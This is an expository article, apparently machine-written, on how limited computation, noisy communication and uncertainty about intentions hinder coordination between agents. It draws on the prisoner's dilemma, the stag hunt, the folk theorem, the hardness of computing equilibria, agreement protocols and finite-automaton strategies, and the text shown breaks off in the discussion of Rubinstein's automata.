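# How Limited Computation, Noisy Communication and Uncertainty About Intentions Hinder Coordination Between Intelligent Agents

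## Games, equilibria and what cooperation requires of an agent

Coordination is the problem of getting several agents to choose actions that fit together. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Even intelligent agents can fail to arrive at a joint plan that would benefit them all. Finding a good plan takes computation, and there may be far too many possible plans to search. The messages agents need to agree on a plan can be lost or misunderstood, and each agent usually has to guess what the others want before it can rely on them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact versions of these difficulties, and much of it starts from two very small games.

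In both games, two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is by an agent's own standards, so an agent's payoffs already include any concern it has for others.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
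| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts this history and illustrates the game with an everyday trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap. Bill is better off keeping his whatever Rose does, and the same is true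 for Rose, so the swap they both want doesn't happen. Any trade that can't be enforced has the same structure.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The outcome need not be good for any agent.

For this argument to hold, A needs to know only its own payoffs. Even if A could see B's choice in advance, it would still defect, as long as B's choice did not depend on A's.

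### The assurance game

The second game is different in exactly this respect. Its usual story comes from Rousseau: hunters can bring down a deer only if everyone stays at their post, and any of them can run off after a hare instead. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave it these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, an agent that defects (chases the hare) gets 3 whatever the other agent does. An agent that cooperates gets 4 if the other also cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Both agents prefer the one where they cooperate, and neither has any reason to cheat once there.

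A's best choice therefore depends on the probability p that it assigns to B's cooperating. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 4p and defecting has a sure payoff of 3, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting only when p is at least 0.75. If A has no idea what B will do and sets p at 0.5, cooperating has an expected payoff of only 2, so A defects. Game theorists call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium here, meaning the one that an agent with such even beliefs would choose.

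Two agents can both be willing to hunt the deer and still defect because each is only 70% confident that the other will hunt. Neither has made a mistake, given what it believed, but each has given the other some evidence that the doubt was justified.

The more agents a plan needs, the more reliable each one has to be. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, while a thousand could hardly do so. Suppose the plan needs everyone, the payoffs stay as above, and each agent cooperates independently with the same probability. In a group of ten, that probability has to be about 97% for the chance that an agent's nine partners all cooperate to reach 75%. In a group of a thousand, it has to be about 99.97%.

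### Conflict of interest and failure to coordinate

Two agents defecting in the prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside as two agents defecting in the assurance game, and small changes in circumstances can turn one game into the other. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) gives the example of two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If each has a pair of oars, each wants to row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles, and they are in an assurance game. If each has a pair of oars but there is no dinner, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather leave the rowing to the other.

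Letting A move first, in full view of B, secures cooperation in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If A cooperates in the assurance game, B gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B cooperates. A can foresee this and cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 by cooperating after A has cooperated and 5 by defecting, so B would defect, and A therefore defects from the start. Hume described this case too, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps the other and both lose their harvest.

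Agents with a shared interest therefore fail to coordinate because they lack information. They have no plan, or no reason to expect each other to follow one, and observing the other's move or receiving a credible message can provide that information. A conflict of interest remains even when the agents have full information, and overcoming it requires changing the payoff from defecting.

### Repetition and the discount factor

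The most familiar incentive to cooperate is the prospect of meeting again. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game many times, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each round it has to wait. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round, since the arithmetic is the same.

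Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma follow a harsh rule known as the trigger strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both sums by (1 − δ), and cooperating is at least as good when

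3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

that is, when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. The denominator is the gap between that one good round and the mutual defection that comes after it. At exactly 0.5 the agents expect, on average, one further round. Defecting gains 2 today and loses 2 in that round, so it comes out even.

Cooperation sustained by the threat of punishment needs an open-ended future. If both agents know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since no one can be punished afterwards. Then nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last, so they defect there as well, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the agents are very certain about each other's reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people in long games of known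 length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

There is a catch even when δ is high. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because against a permanent defector nothing beats defecting. Take δ = 0.6 and suppose that the trigger strategy and permanent defection are the only options. A's expected totals are then:

| | B plays trigger | B always defects |
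|---|---|---|
| A plays trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| A always defects | 6.5 | 2.5 |

This is an assurance game. Skyrms made the same calculation with slightly different payoffs and concluded that repetition had turned the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt without solving it. In the table, A gains 1 by playing trigger if B does too and loses 1 if B doesn't, so A has to be at least 50% confident that B will play trigger. For these payoffs, the minimum confidence is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which falls as A becomes more patient but does not reach zero. At δ = 0.5 A must be certain, and at δ = 0.9 about 6% is enough.

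### The folk theorem and what it assumes

The general result about repeated games is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state it and give a short proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each agent has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, since an agent can always defect. For any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that put every agent above its floor, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium that delivers them, provided the agents care enough about the future.

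The proof generalises the trigger strategy. Everyone follows the pattern, and if one agent departs from it, the others hold that agent to its floor from then on. A patient agent loses more from this permanent punishment than it gains by departing. But punishing may also hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. For two agents, Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by making the punishment last a fixed number of rounds and restarting it after any further departure. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need this change, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single game.

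The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it allows many other equilibria too. Mutual defection forever is still one. Another is a lopsided arrangement in which both agents cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and only B cooperates in even-numbered ones. A then averages about 4 per round and B about 1.5. B will accept this once δ passes about 0.84, because permanent mutual defection would give it only 1 per round. Agents that all want to cooperate can therefore still disagree about which arrangement to adopt, and the theorem provides no way to choose between them.

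It also takes three things for granted, besides patience.

The first is unlimited computation. The proof takes the pattern of play and the punishment as given, but real agents have to find them. Nobody knows a fast method for finding an equilibrium of a general game, even with two players.

The folk theorem also assumes that agents observe each other's actions perfectly. A trigger strategy can't punish a defection that nobody notices, and it will punish one that agents wrongly believe happened. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) relaxes this assumption by studying agents that see only a public result, such as a joint output, that depends partly on chance. Its central condition for the theorem to hold is, roughly, that the results let the agents tell, over time, which of them departed from the plan. If slacking by either of two partners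 affects their output in exactly the same way, the condition fails, and they can't direct the punishment at the one who slacked.

The last condition is that the agents know each other's payoffs. The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs in the table, and an agent that doesn't know the other's payoffs or patience cannot tell whether its threat is big enough. But uncertainty can also help cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin considered games with a known end in which there is a small chance that an agent has unusual motives. That chance blocks the backward argument from the last round, and if the game is long enough, nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows becomes possible again, including cooperation. Which outcomes are possible depends on which unusual motives the agents suspect in each other.

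### Three tasks for a cooperating agent

Take those assumptions away, and an agent that wants to cooperate has work to do:

1. It has to find a joint plan that is good for both agents and that neither would gain by abandoning. The limit here is computation, together with the number of messages it takes to pool what each agent knows.
2. It has to establish that both will follow the plan. Here the limit is noise: messages fail to arrive, agents carry out actions wrongly, and they misperceive what others did.
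3. It has to judge what the other agent wants. Observed behaviour usually fits several different goals, so the limit is uncertainty about intentions.

An agent can do well at two of these and fail at the other. Meeting the 75% requirement in the assurance game depends on both the second and the third, because doubt about whether B got the message and doubt about whether B means well lower the same probability.

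AI researchers had worked on parts of this for decades, but the field's best-known successes came in games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) counted citations and found that roughly 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they argued for shifting effort to four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. The first two correspond fairly closely to the tasks above. Commitments and institutions mostly change the game so that agents have less to establish or judge.

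The example for understanding isolates the third task. Two researchers, A and B, each choose between problem C and problem D. B prefers C whatever A does. A doesn't mind which problem they work on, so long as they work on it together. A gets 1 for a match, 0 for working on D alone and −0.1 for working on C alone. The only equilibrium is for both to choose C, which gives each of them 1, their highest payoff. They reach it if A knows B's preferences. If A doesn't know them and thinks the chance that B will choose C is below about 52%, A chooses D. B still chooses C, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.5.

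## The computing and messages needed to find a joint plan

Finding a joint plan is easy in a two-by-two game, where an agent can check all four cells of the payoff table. With 30 agents and two actions each, the table has 2^30 cells, more than a billion, and each cell holds 30 payoffs. Some games also have no equilibrium in which every agent plays a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed action loses to some reply, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action with probability one third, which is called a mixed strategy.

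John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may use mixed strategies. His proof doesn't give a fast way to find one.

### Why equilibria are hard to find

Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. At size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

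Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, quickly solves two-agent games of pure conflict, known as zero-sum games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) explained in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* why there is probably no fast method for solving games in general.

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of notoriously hard problems. Such a proof is very unlikely to work for finding an equilibrium, because NP-complete problems are hard due to the possibility that no solution exists, and every game has an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues instead linked the problem to a puzzle called End of the Line.

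A solver has to search a huge collection of points connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. The arrows can therefore form only lines and loops. The solver starts at a point where a line begins and has to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the first line has to stop somewhere. The solver can quickly look up the neighbours of any point, but there may be 2^n points. Following the line always works, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

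PPAD is the class of problems that translate into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End of the Line translates into it, which means a fast method for the problem would also solve End of the Line quickly.

A game can be turned into the puzzle using a map that takes any set of mixed strategies and shifts each dissatisfied agent's probabilities a little towards actions it would prefer. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved. No agent wants to change strategy at that point, so it is an equilibrium. In two dimensions, an algorithm can search for it by dividing the space into tiny triangles, colouring each corner by the direction in which the map pushes it, and walking from triangle to triangle across edges with one particular pair of colours. The walk can't leave the space or cross itself, and it ends at a triangle with all three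 colours, where the map pushes neighbouring points in conflicting directions. A continuous map can do that only if it hardly moves them, so the strategies there form an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing.

The proof of hardness uses the opposite translation, building games whose equilibria do arithmetic. Let agents x, y, z and w each choose "stop" or "go", and let X, Y and Z be the probabilities that x, y and z go. Agent w's expected payoff is X·Y for stopping and Z for going, and z is rewarded for doing the opposite of w. If Z were larger than X·Y, w would go, so z would stop and Z would be 0, a contradiction. If Z were smaller, w would stop, so z would go and Z would be 1, again a contradiction. So Z equals X·Y in equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues chained such pieces together to build games whose equilibria encode the answers to End of the Line.

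Their proof needed at least three players. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players, which surprised researchers because two-player equilibria are simpler in other respects. Cooperating agents usually also want a good equilibrium, which is harder to find. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-complete.

### Repeated games with three or more agents

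The folk theorem shows that many outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game, so it seemed that one of them should be easy to find.

In a repeated game between two agents, each agent's floor is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Linear programming can calculate this floor quickly by solving a zero-sum game in which the other agent tries only to minimize the agent's payoff. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this method in 2005 to find an equilibrium of any two-agent repeated game in polynomial time.

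With three agents, two have to punish the third, and how far they can lower its payoff can depend on whether they can coordinate their random choices. Suppose A and B each secretly choose heads or tails while C guesses a side. C's payoff is 0 if A and B match on the side C didn't guess, and 1 otherwise. If A and B toss separate coins, C gets 0 a quarter of the time and averages 0.75, and no other pair of independent strategies gives C a lower average. If A and B could both follow one secret coin, C would average only 0.5. If C could see that coin, C would get 1 every time.

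*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that it is NP-hard to compute, even approximately, how low two agents who punish independently can keep a third agent's payoff. Agents may not need the harshest possible punishment, so this alone doesn't make equilibria hard to find. The paper's main result is that they are hard to find, which it proves by adding one player to a game whose equilibria are already hard to compute.

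Any game between A and B can be extended by adding a kibitzer, an onlooker who offers unwanted advice. In every round, A and B choose actions as before, and the kibitzer names one of the two agents and an alternative action for that agent. The named agent pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by switching to the alternative. If it would have lost by switching, the kibitzer pays it the amount it would have lost. These payments replace all the original payoffs.

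In the stag hunt with Skyrms's payoffs, suppose A hunts the deer while B chases a hare. In the original game, A would get 0 but could have got 3 by chasing a hare, so the kibitzer gains 3 by naming A and "hare". If both hunt the deer, the kibitzer loses 1 by giving the same advice, because switching would reduce A's payoff from 4 to 3.

The proof has four steps:

1. The kibitzer can always average at least 0 by naming A and drawing the alternative from A's own mixed strategy.
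2. A and B can each get at least 0 by playing a best reply to the other in the original game, since no advice then improves on what they did.
3. All payments sum to zero, so in any equilibrium of the repeated game everyone averages exactly 0.
4. If A and B ever played something that was not an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could name the better action, collect the gain, and copy A from then on. It would average more than 0, which step 3 rules out.

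A and B must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round. This means that a fast algorithm for finding equilibria of three-agent repeated games could also find an equilibrium of any two-agent game, which is a PPAD-hard problem. Finding an equilibrium of a three-agent repeated game is therefore PPAD-hard too, even if a close approximation is enough, and even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

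However, the construction removes most of the benefit of repetition. In the kibitzer's version of the prisoner's dilemma, A and B can't sustain cooperation, because the kibitzer takes 2 from one of them each time and no future reward makes up for it. Borgs and colleagues describe a variant in which agents can also hurt each other slightly, which leaves a little room for threats. Many real dilemmas have large gains from cooperation and an obvious bad equilibrium, such as everyone defecting. Patient agents, however many there are, can use that equilibrium as the punishment and avoid the hard computation.

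### Punishers that share a secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted the proof but not the conclusion. Borgs and colleagues had required the agents to follow fast programs, yet their equilibrium had to withstand a deviator with unlimited computing power. Their agents also kept no private memory from one round to the next. Halpern and colleagues changed both assumptions, and found a polynomial-time method that produces the following strategy:

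1. Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium of the single game. This is a way of drawing joint actions at random such that an agent told only its own part has no reason to do anything else, much as a driver has no reason to ignore a traffic light. The agents repeat a fixed sequence of joint actions with nearly the same average payoffs.
2. If C deviates, each of the others generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. They broadcast the public keys through their moves in the game, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1.
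3. One punisher picks a random number, encrypts it with each fellow punisher's public key, and sends the results through its moves as well. C sees everything but can't decrypt it.
4. The punishers use the shared number to generate identical sequences of random-looking choices, and punish C jointly from then on.

The shared number serves as the secret coin and also removes the hard computation. Two punishers acting on one secret draw are in effect a single agent, so punishing C becomes a zero-sum game that linear programming can solve. In the kibitzer's game, A and B can hold the kibitzer's payoff to about 0 by secretly drawing their actions from a correlated equilibrium, without finding a Nash equilibrium.

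C can still profit while the others exchange keys. Suppose the exchange takes 1,000 rounds and C gains at most 1 in each. With a discount factor of 0.99999, each round has a weight of at most 0.00001 in C's average payoff, so the whole exchange raises that average by at most 0.01. The method therefore needs patient agents and gives only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

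| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a deviator can compute | anything | whatever a polynomial-time program can |
| What agents remember | the public record of moves | that record and private notes |
| Public-key encryption | plays no role | has to be secure |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium with three or more agents | PPAD-hard | polynomial time, if agents are patient enough |

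The result depends mainly on the limit on deviators' computing power. Private memory makes no real difference without that limit, because an unlimited agent could reconstruct whatever the others were keeping to themselves. Limited computation helps cooperation here because the punishment relies on C being unable to break the code.

The assumptions of Halpern and colleagues seem more realistic for agents that are computer programs, but they are still demanding. Every agent has to see every move correctly, and the number of agents has to stay fixed, except in networks where each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. The agents also have to run matching strategies from the start, so the folk theorem's problem of choosing among many equilibria remains.

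### How many messages agreement takes

So far, every agent has known the whole game. More often, each agent knows only some of the facts that determine whether a plan is good, so the agents have to exchange messages before choosing one.

Robert Aumann's classic agreement theorem of 1976 concerns agents that update their probabilities by the rules of probability theory and have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they learned different things. If their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), then the estimates must be equal, even if neither agent knows the other's evidence.

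Suppose a plan needs two roads to be open, and each road independently has a 50% chance of being open. Agent A checks one road and agent B checks the other. Both find their road open, so each puts the plan's chance of success at 50%. When A announces 50%, B can tell that A's road is open, since A would otherwise have announced 0%. B raises its estimate to 100% and announces it, and A then raises its own estimate to 100%.

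*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) gives an upper limit on the length of such conversations. Suppose two agents take turns announcing their current estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and want to end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − q. They need at most 1/(qε²) messages, regardless of how much each agent knows. If ε and q are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, and halving ε raises it to 4,000.

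The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates over all the situations the agents might be in. As an agent learns more, its estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, and this average rises. As long as the probability that the agents' estimates differ by more than ε is at least q, each message raises the average by more than qε². The average cannot exceed 1, so the conversation must end within 1/(qε²) messages.

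Agents can agree on how likely a plan is to work without finding out whether it will. Suppose a plan works only if A's and B's radios are on the same one of two channels, and each agent knows only its own setting. Each announces a 50% chance of success, so they agree immediately and never revise their estimates, although telling each other their channels would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) includes among its open questions when the estimate that agents agree on is roughly correct.

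The common prior is also a very strong assumption. Aaronson gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90% on average after he hears hers. People who disagree don't usually expect this. Aaronson concluded that complexity isn't a major barrier to agreement and that attention should return to where different priors come from.

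### Agents without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the common prior. In this model, N agents have to agree on M tasks, and each task has up to D possible states, a state being one complete description of the relevant facts. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's model. Leaving out constant factors, the number of messages is at most

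MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²q²).

For two agents and one task, Nayebi simplifies this to D + 1/(ε²q²). With ε and q at 0.1, the second part is 10,000. D grows much faster, because every extra yes/no fact doubles the number of states:

| Yes/no facts | States (D) | Limit with a common prior | Limit without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 11,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 1,058,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,000 | 1,073,751,824 |

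At a thousand messages a second, 30 facts would take about 12 days and 50 facts about 36,000 years.

These are upper limits for one method, and agents can sometimes do far better. If A and B have between them observed all 30 facts, they can tell each other what they observed, which takes 30 bits. Once both know the true state, their priors no longer matter. Different priors remain a problem for things neither agent has observed.

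Nayebi also gives a lower limit for every method. In the worst case, agents have to exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For ten agents, ten tasks and ε at 0.1, that is about 3,300 bits, or a short paragraph of text. The amount becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks or agents is enormous, and Nayebi is mainly concerned with one such case, attempts to give AI systems a complete list of human values.

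Even the N² factor looks too high. The proof requires log(1/ε) bits for each pair of agents and adds these up over all pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, each agent holds a number and the agents have to agree on the sum. They could send their rounded numbers to one agent, which would add them up and send back the total. The number of bits would then grow roughly as N log(N/ε).

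The AAAI conference version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a stronger lower limit for a narrower class of methods. The limit applies to agents that first build a common prior in a particular way and change their beliefs only gradually with each bit. They need at least on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their priors are. So D does matter for these agents, but the term containing it shrinks in proportion as their priors get closer.

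### Agents that have to estimate

These counts assume that agents can do unlimited calculation between messages. A real agent has to estimate what a message implies, for example by sampling. Agent A imagines many situations B might be in and works out what B would have said in each. To do this, A also has to imagine how B would have interpreted A's earlier messages, and so on back to the start. Each message multiplies the work, so at 100 samples per message, a conversation of eight messages takes on the order of 100^8, or 10^16, samples.

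Small sampling errors can also change which message an agent sends when its estimate is near the boundary between two messages. Aaronson solved this by having agents add a small random error to the numbers they report, which hides the sampling errors. Nayebi does the same, partly to represent messages whose intent is unclear. Every message still arrives, and the added noise doesn't stop the agents from agreeing, but the sampling takes an enormous amount of computation. In Aaronson's version, the computing time is exponential in 1/(q³ε⁶), which is a billion when q and ε are both 0.1. Without a common prior, Nayebi's upper limit on computing time is also exponential in the number of states and in the square of the number of agents.

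Nayebi works out a case with two agents, a common prior, one task, and very loose tolerances of 0.5. By Aaronson's formula, agents with unlimited computing power would need at most eight messages. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's formula gives a step count that is about 19 trillion digits long. This is again an upper limit for one method, and it assumes a very strict standard, under which even an observer with unlimited computing power must find it hard to tell the agents from perfect reasoners. Two agents that only wanted to settle on a plan would have no reason to meet that standard.

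Rare events are a better-established difficulty. Nayebi proves that two agents who rely on this kind of sampling, and whose priors differ only slightly, may need a number of samples inversely proportional to the difference. If they disagree about an accident with a probability of around one in a million, they may need about a million samples before the disagreement shows up.

### From worst cases to real agents

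The hardness results rule out a guarantee that intelligent agents will quickly find an equilibrium whenever one exists. We can infer much less from them about how often real agents will fail because finding one takes too much computation.

In *Technical Perspective* (2009), a commentary on the PPAD result, Ehud Kalai raised the main objection, that the proofs concern the worst possible game for any given method. He argued that a game designed to defeat a method is unlikely to come up in economic or political life. Researchers have found fast methods for many restricted classes of games, such as those with a fixed number of actions in which an agent cares how many others choose each action but not who they are, as in some models of traffic and markets. Other fast methods succeed with high probability when the payoffs are random. Some methods that are slow in the worst case also work well in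 practice, as the best-known method for linear programming did for decades.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed, however, that small random changes to a hard game's payoffs don't remove the difficulty. Unless PPAD problems are easy, no method is fast on average in the neighbourhood of every game. The good results for random games depend on drawing all the payoffs from scratch.

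Approximation is of limited help. Chen and colleagues proved that finding a close approximation is also PPAD-hard if the permitted gain from deviating must shrink as the game grows. For a fixed permitted gain ε and payoffs between 0 and 1, a known method takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, where n is the number of actions. This grows much more slowly than 2^n as n increases. But with 100 actions, ε at 0.1 and the constant in the exponent taken as 1, the method needs about 10^920 steps. Trying every combination of actions that two agents might mix between takes only about 10^60.

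A better option is to settle for a correlated equilibrium, which is easy to compute if agents have a shared random signal to act on. Simple learning rules also lead agents towards one quickly. Borgs and colleagues objected that in repeated games with three or more agents, following such a rule is not in general an agent's best reply to others who follow it, so a self-interested agent might abandon it. This is a serious problem for rivals, but it matters much less for agents with the same goals, because they have no reason to exploit one another.

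Beliefs also usually have structure that the worst cases lack. A prior over 30 yes/no facts can require a billion numbers, but if the facts are independent, 30 numbers describe it and the agents can exchange them. Agents may not need to compare whole beliefs either. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents can reach approximate agreement in about 1/(εq) rounds by telling each other only which action they currently favour, however many quantities their beliefs cover. If ε and q are both 0.1, that is on the order of 100 rounds.

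However, Kalai also pointed out that the hardness results apply even to a single solver that sees the whole game and can tell every agent what to do. Scattered agents have a harder task because they must find the same equilibrium without anyone in charge.

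## How limited memory can help or harm cooperation

An agent that has found a plan still needs memory to carry it out. It has to keep track of what the other agent has done and sometimes how many rounds are left. But in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, a poor memory can make cooperation possible.

### Backward induction

Suppose two agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know the number of rounds in advance. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator gets 0. The defector usually gets 5, so the temptation to defect is slightly weaker here.

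If both players always cooperate, each gets 300. But in every equilibrium both defect in all 100 rounds, and each gets 100. This follows by backward induction, the earlier argument that a known last round rules out cooperation in that round and then in each round before it.

The argument covers every possible strategy. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman points out that the number of strategies in the 100-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Most of these strategies are far too complicated for any real agent.

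### Automata too small to count

A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other agent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move, needs two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
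|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Punishing | defect | Friendly | Punishing |

The best reply to tit-for-tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, for a total payoff of 301. An automaton needs 100 states to do this. The other agent cooperates in every round, so the automaton can only keep track of the round through its own state. If it returned to an earlier state before round 100, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperative moves and never defect.

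A smaller automaton can defect earlier, but this lowers its score. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 4 + 1 = 5, while cooperating in both earns 6. Defecting once and then cooperating again earns only 4 + 0 = 4. So if both agents are limited to between 2 and 99 states, tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, and they cooperate to the end. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition, which is that each agent must be allowed at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

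The payoff for defecting against a cooperator matters here. If it were 5, a three-state automaton could beat tit-for-tat over seven rounds by defecting in rounds 3 and 7 and cooperating in the others. It would total 22, compared with 21 for cooperating throughout. Three states are enough because tit-for-tat's retaliation in round 4 signals the automaton to start counting again. The trigger strategy prevents this because it never cooperates again after a defection.

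### Keeping a larger memory busy

Abraham Neyman's original result, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), covers much larger automata. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds, T, is large enough and both agents have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each agent's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If a million rounds is enough for k = 3, the range is 100 to 10^18 states.

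An automaton with 10^18 states can easily count to a million, so the agents have to give it something else to remember. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis worked out a version of this in 1994, which lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Rationality and Complexity*, break into steps:

1. In the opening rounds, each agent plays a string of moves that serves as its "business card".
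2. The agents play a few more rounds to even out any difference in score.
3. They cooperate for a while and then play back a combination of the two cards. They repeat this until the game ends.
4. If either agent departs from the pattern, the other defects forever.

Suppose the cards are random, each card is 10 moves long, and the 10,000 rounds of play are divided into 100 stretches of 100 rounds. There are 1,024 possible cards, and an automaton needs about 100 states for each one to remember the card and its place in the current stretch, or roughly 100,000 states in total. To recognise the last stretch as well, it would need about 100 times as many. An agent with only 100,000 states could count to the end for one card only by forgetting about 100 others. Whenever the other agent played one of those forgotten cards, the first agent would lose nearly all the benefits of cooperation.

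Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also found limits on how large the automata can be. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives them for a game of n rounds:

- If both agents have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.
- If at least one agent has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both average more than 3 − ε.

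For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.0076, so in a game of 10,000 rounds one agent must have fewer than about 2^76 states. Only one agent has to be limited, and Neyman developed this point in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*.

Machines need little memory to have this many states, because b bits of memory give 2^b states. In the 100-round game, 99 bits per agent, or about 12 bytes, are enough to bring back defection in every round. Limiting the length of an agent's program instead of its memory gives a similar result. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Lacôte showed in 2005 that cooperation is possible only if one agent's strategy has a description substantially shorter than the number of rounds. A hard cap on memory or program length is therefore a poor explanation of why two ordinary computers would cooperate for 100 rounds.

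The business-card equilibrium is also fragile, because one misread move in a card is enough to set off permanent punishment. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this approach for getting cooperation by using up the machine's memory with a complicated pattern, which collapses under noise.

### When every state has a price

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) lets agents have any number of states but penalizes them slightly in every round for each state they have, whether or not they use it. The game has no last round. Agents care first about their long-run average payoff, and they reduce their number of states only when doing so doesn't lower that payoff.

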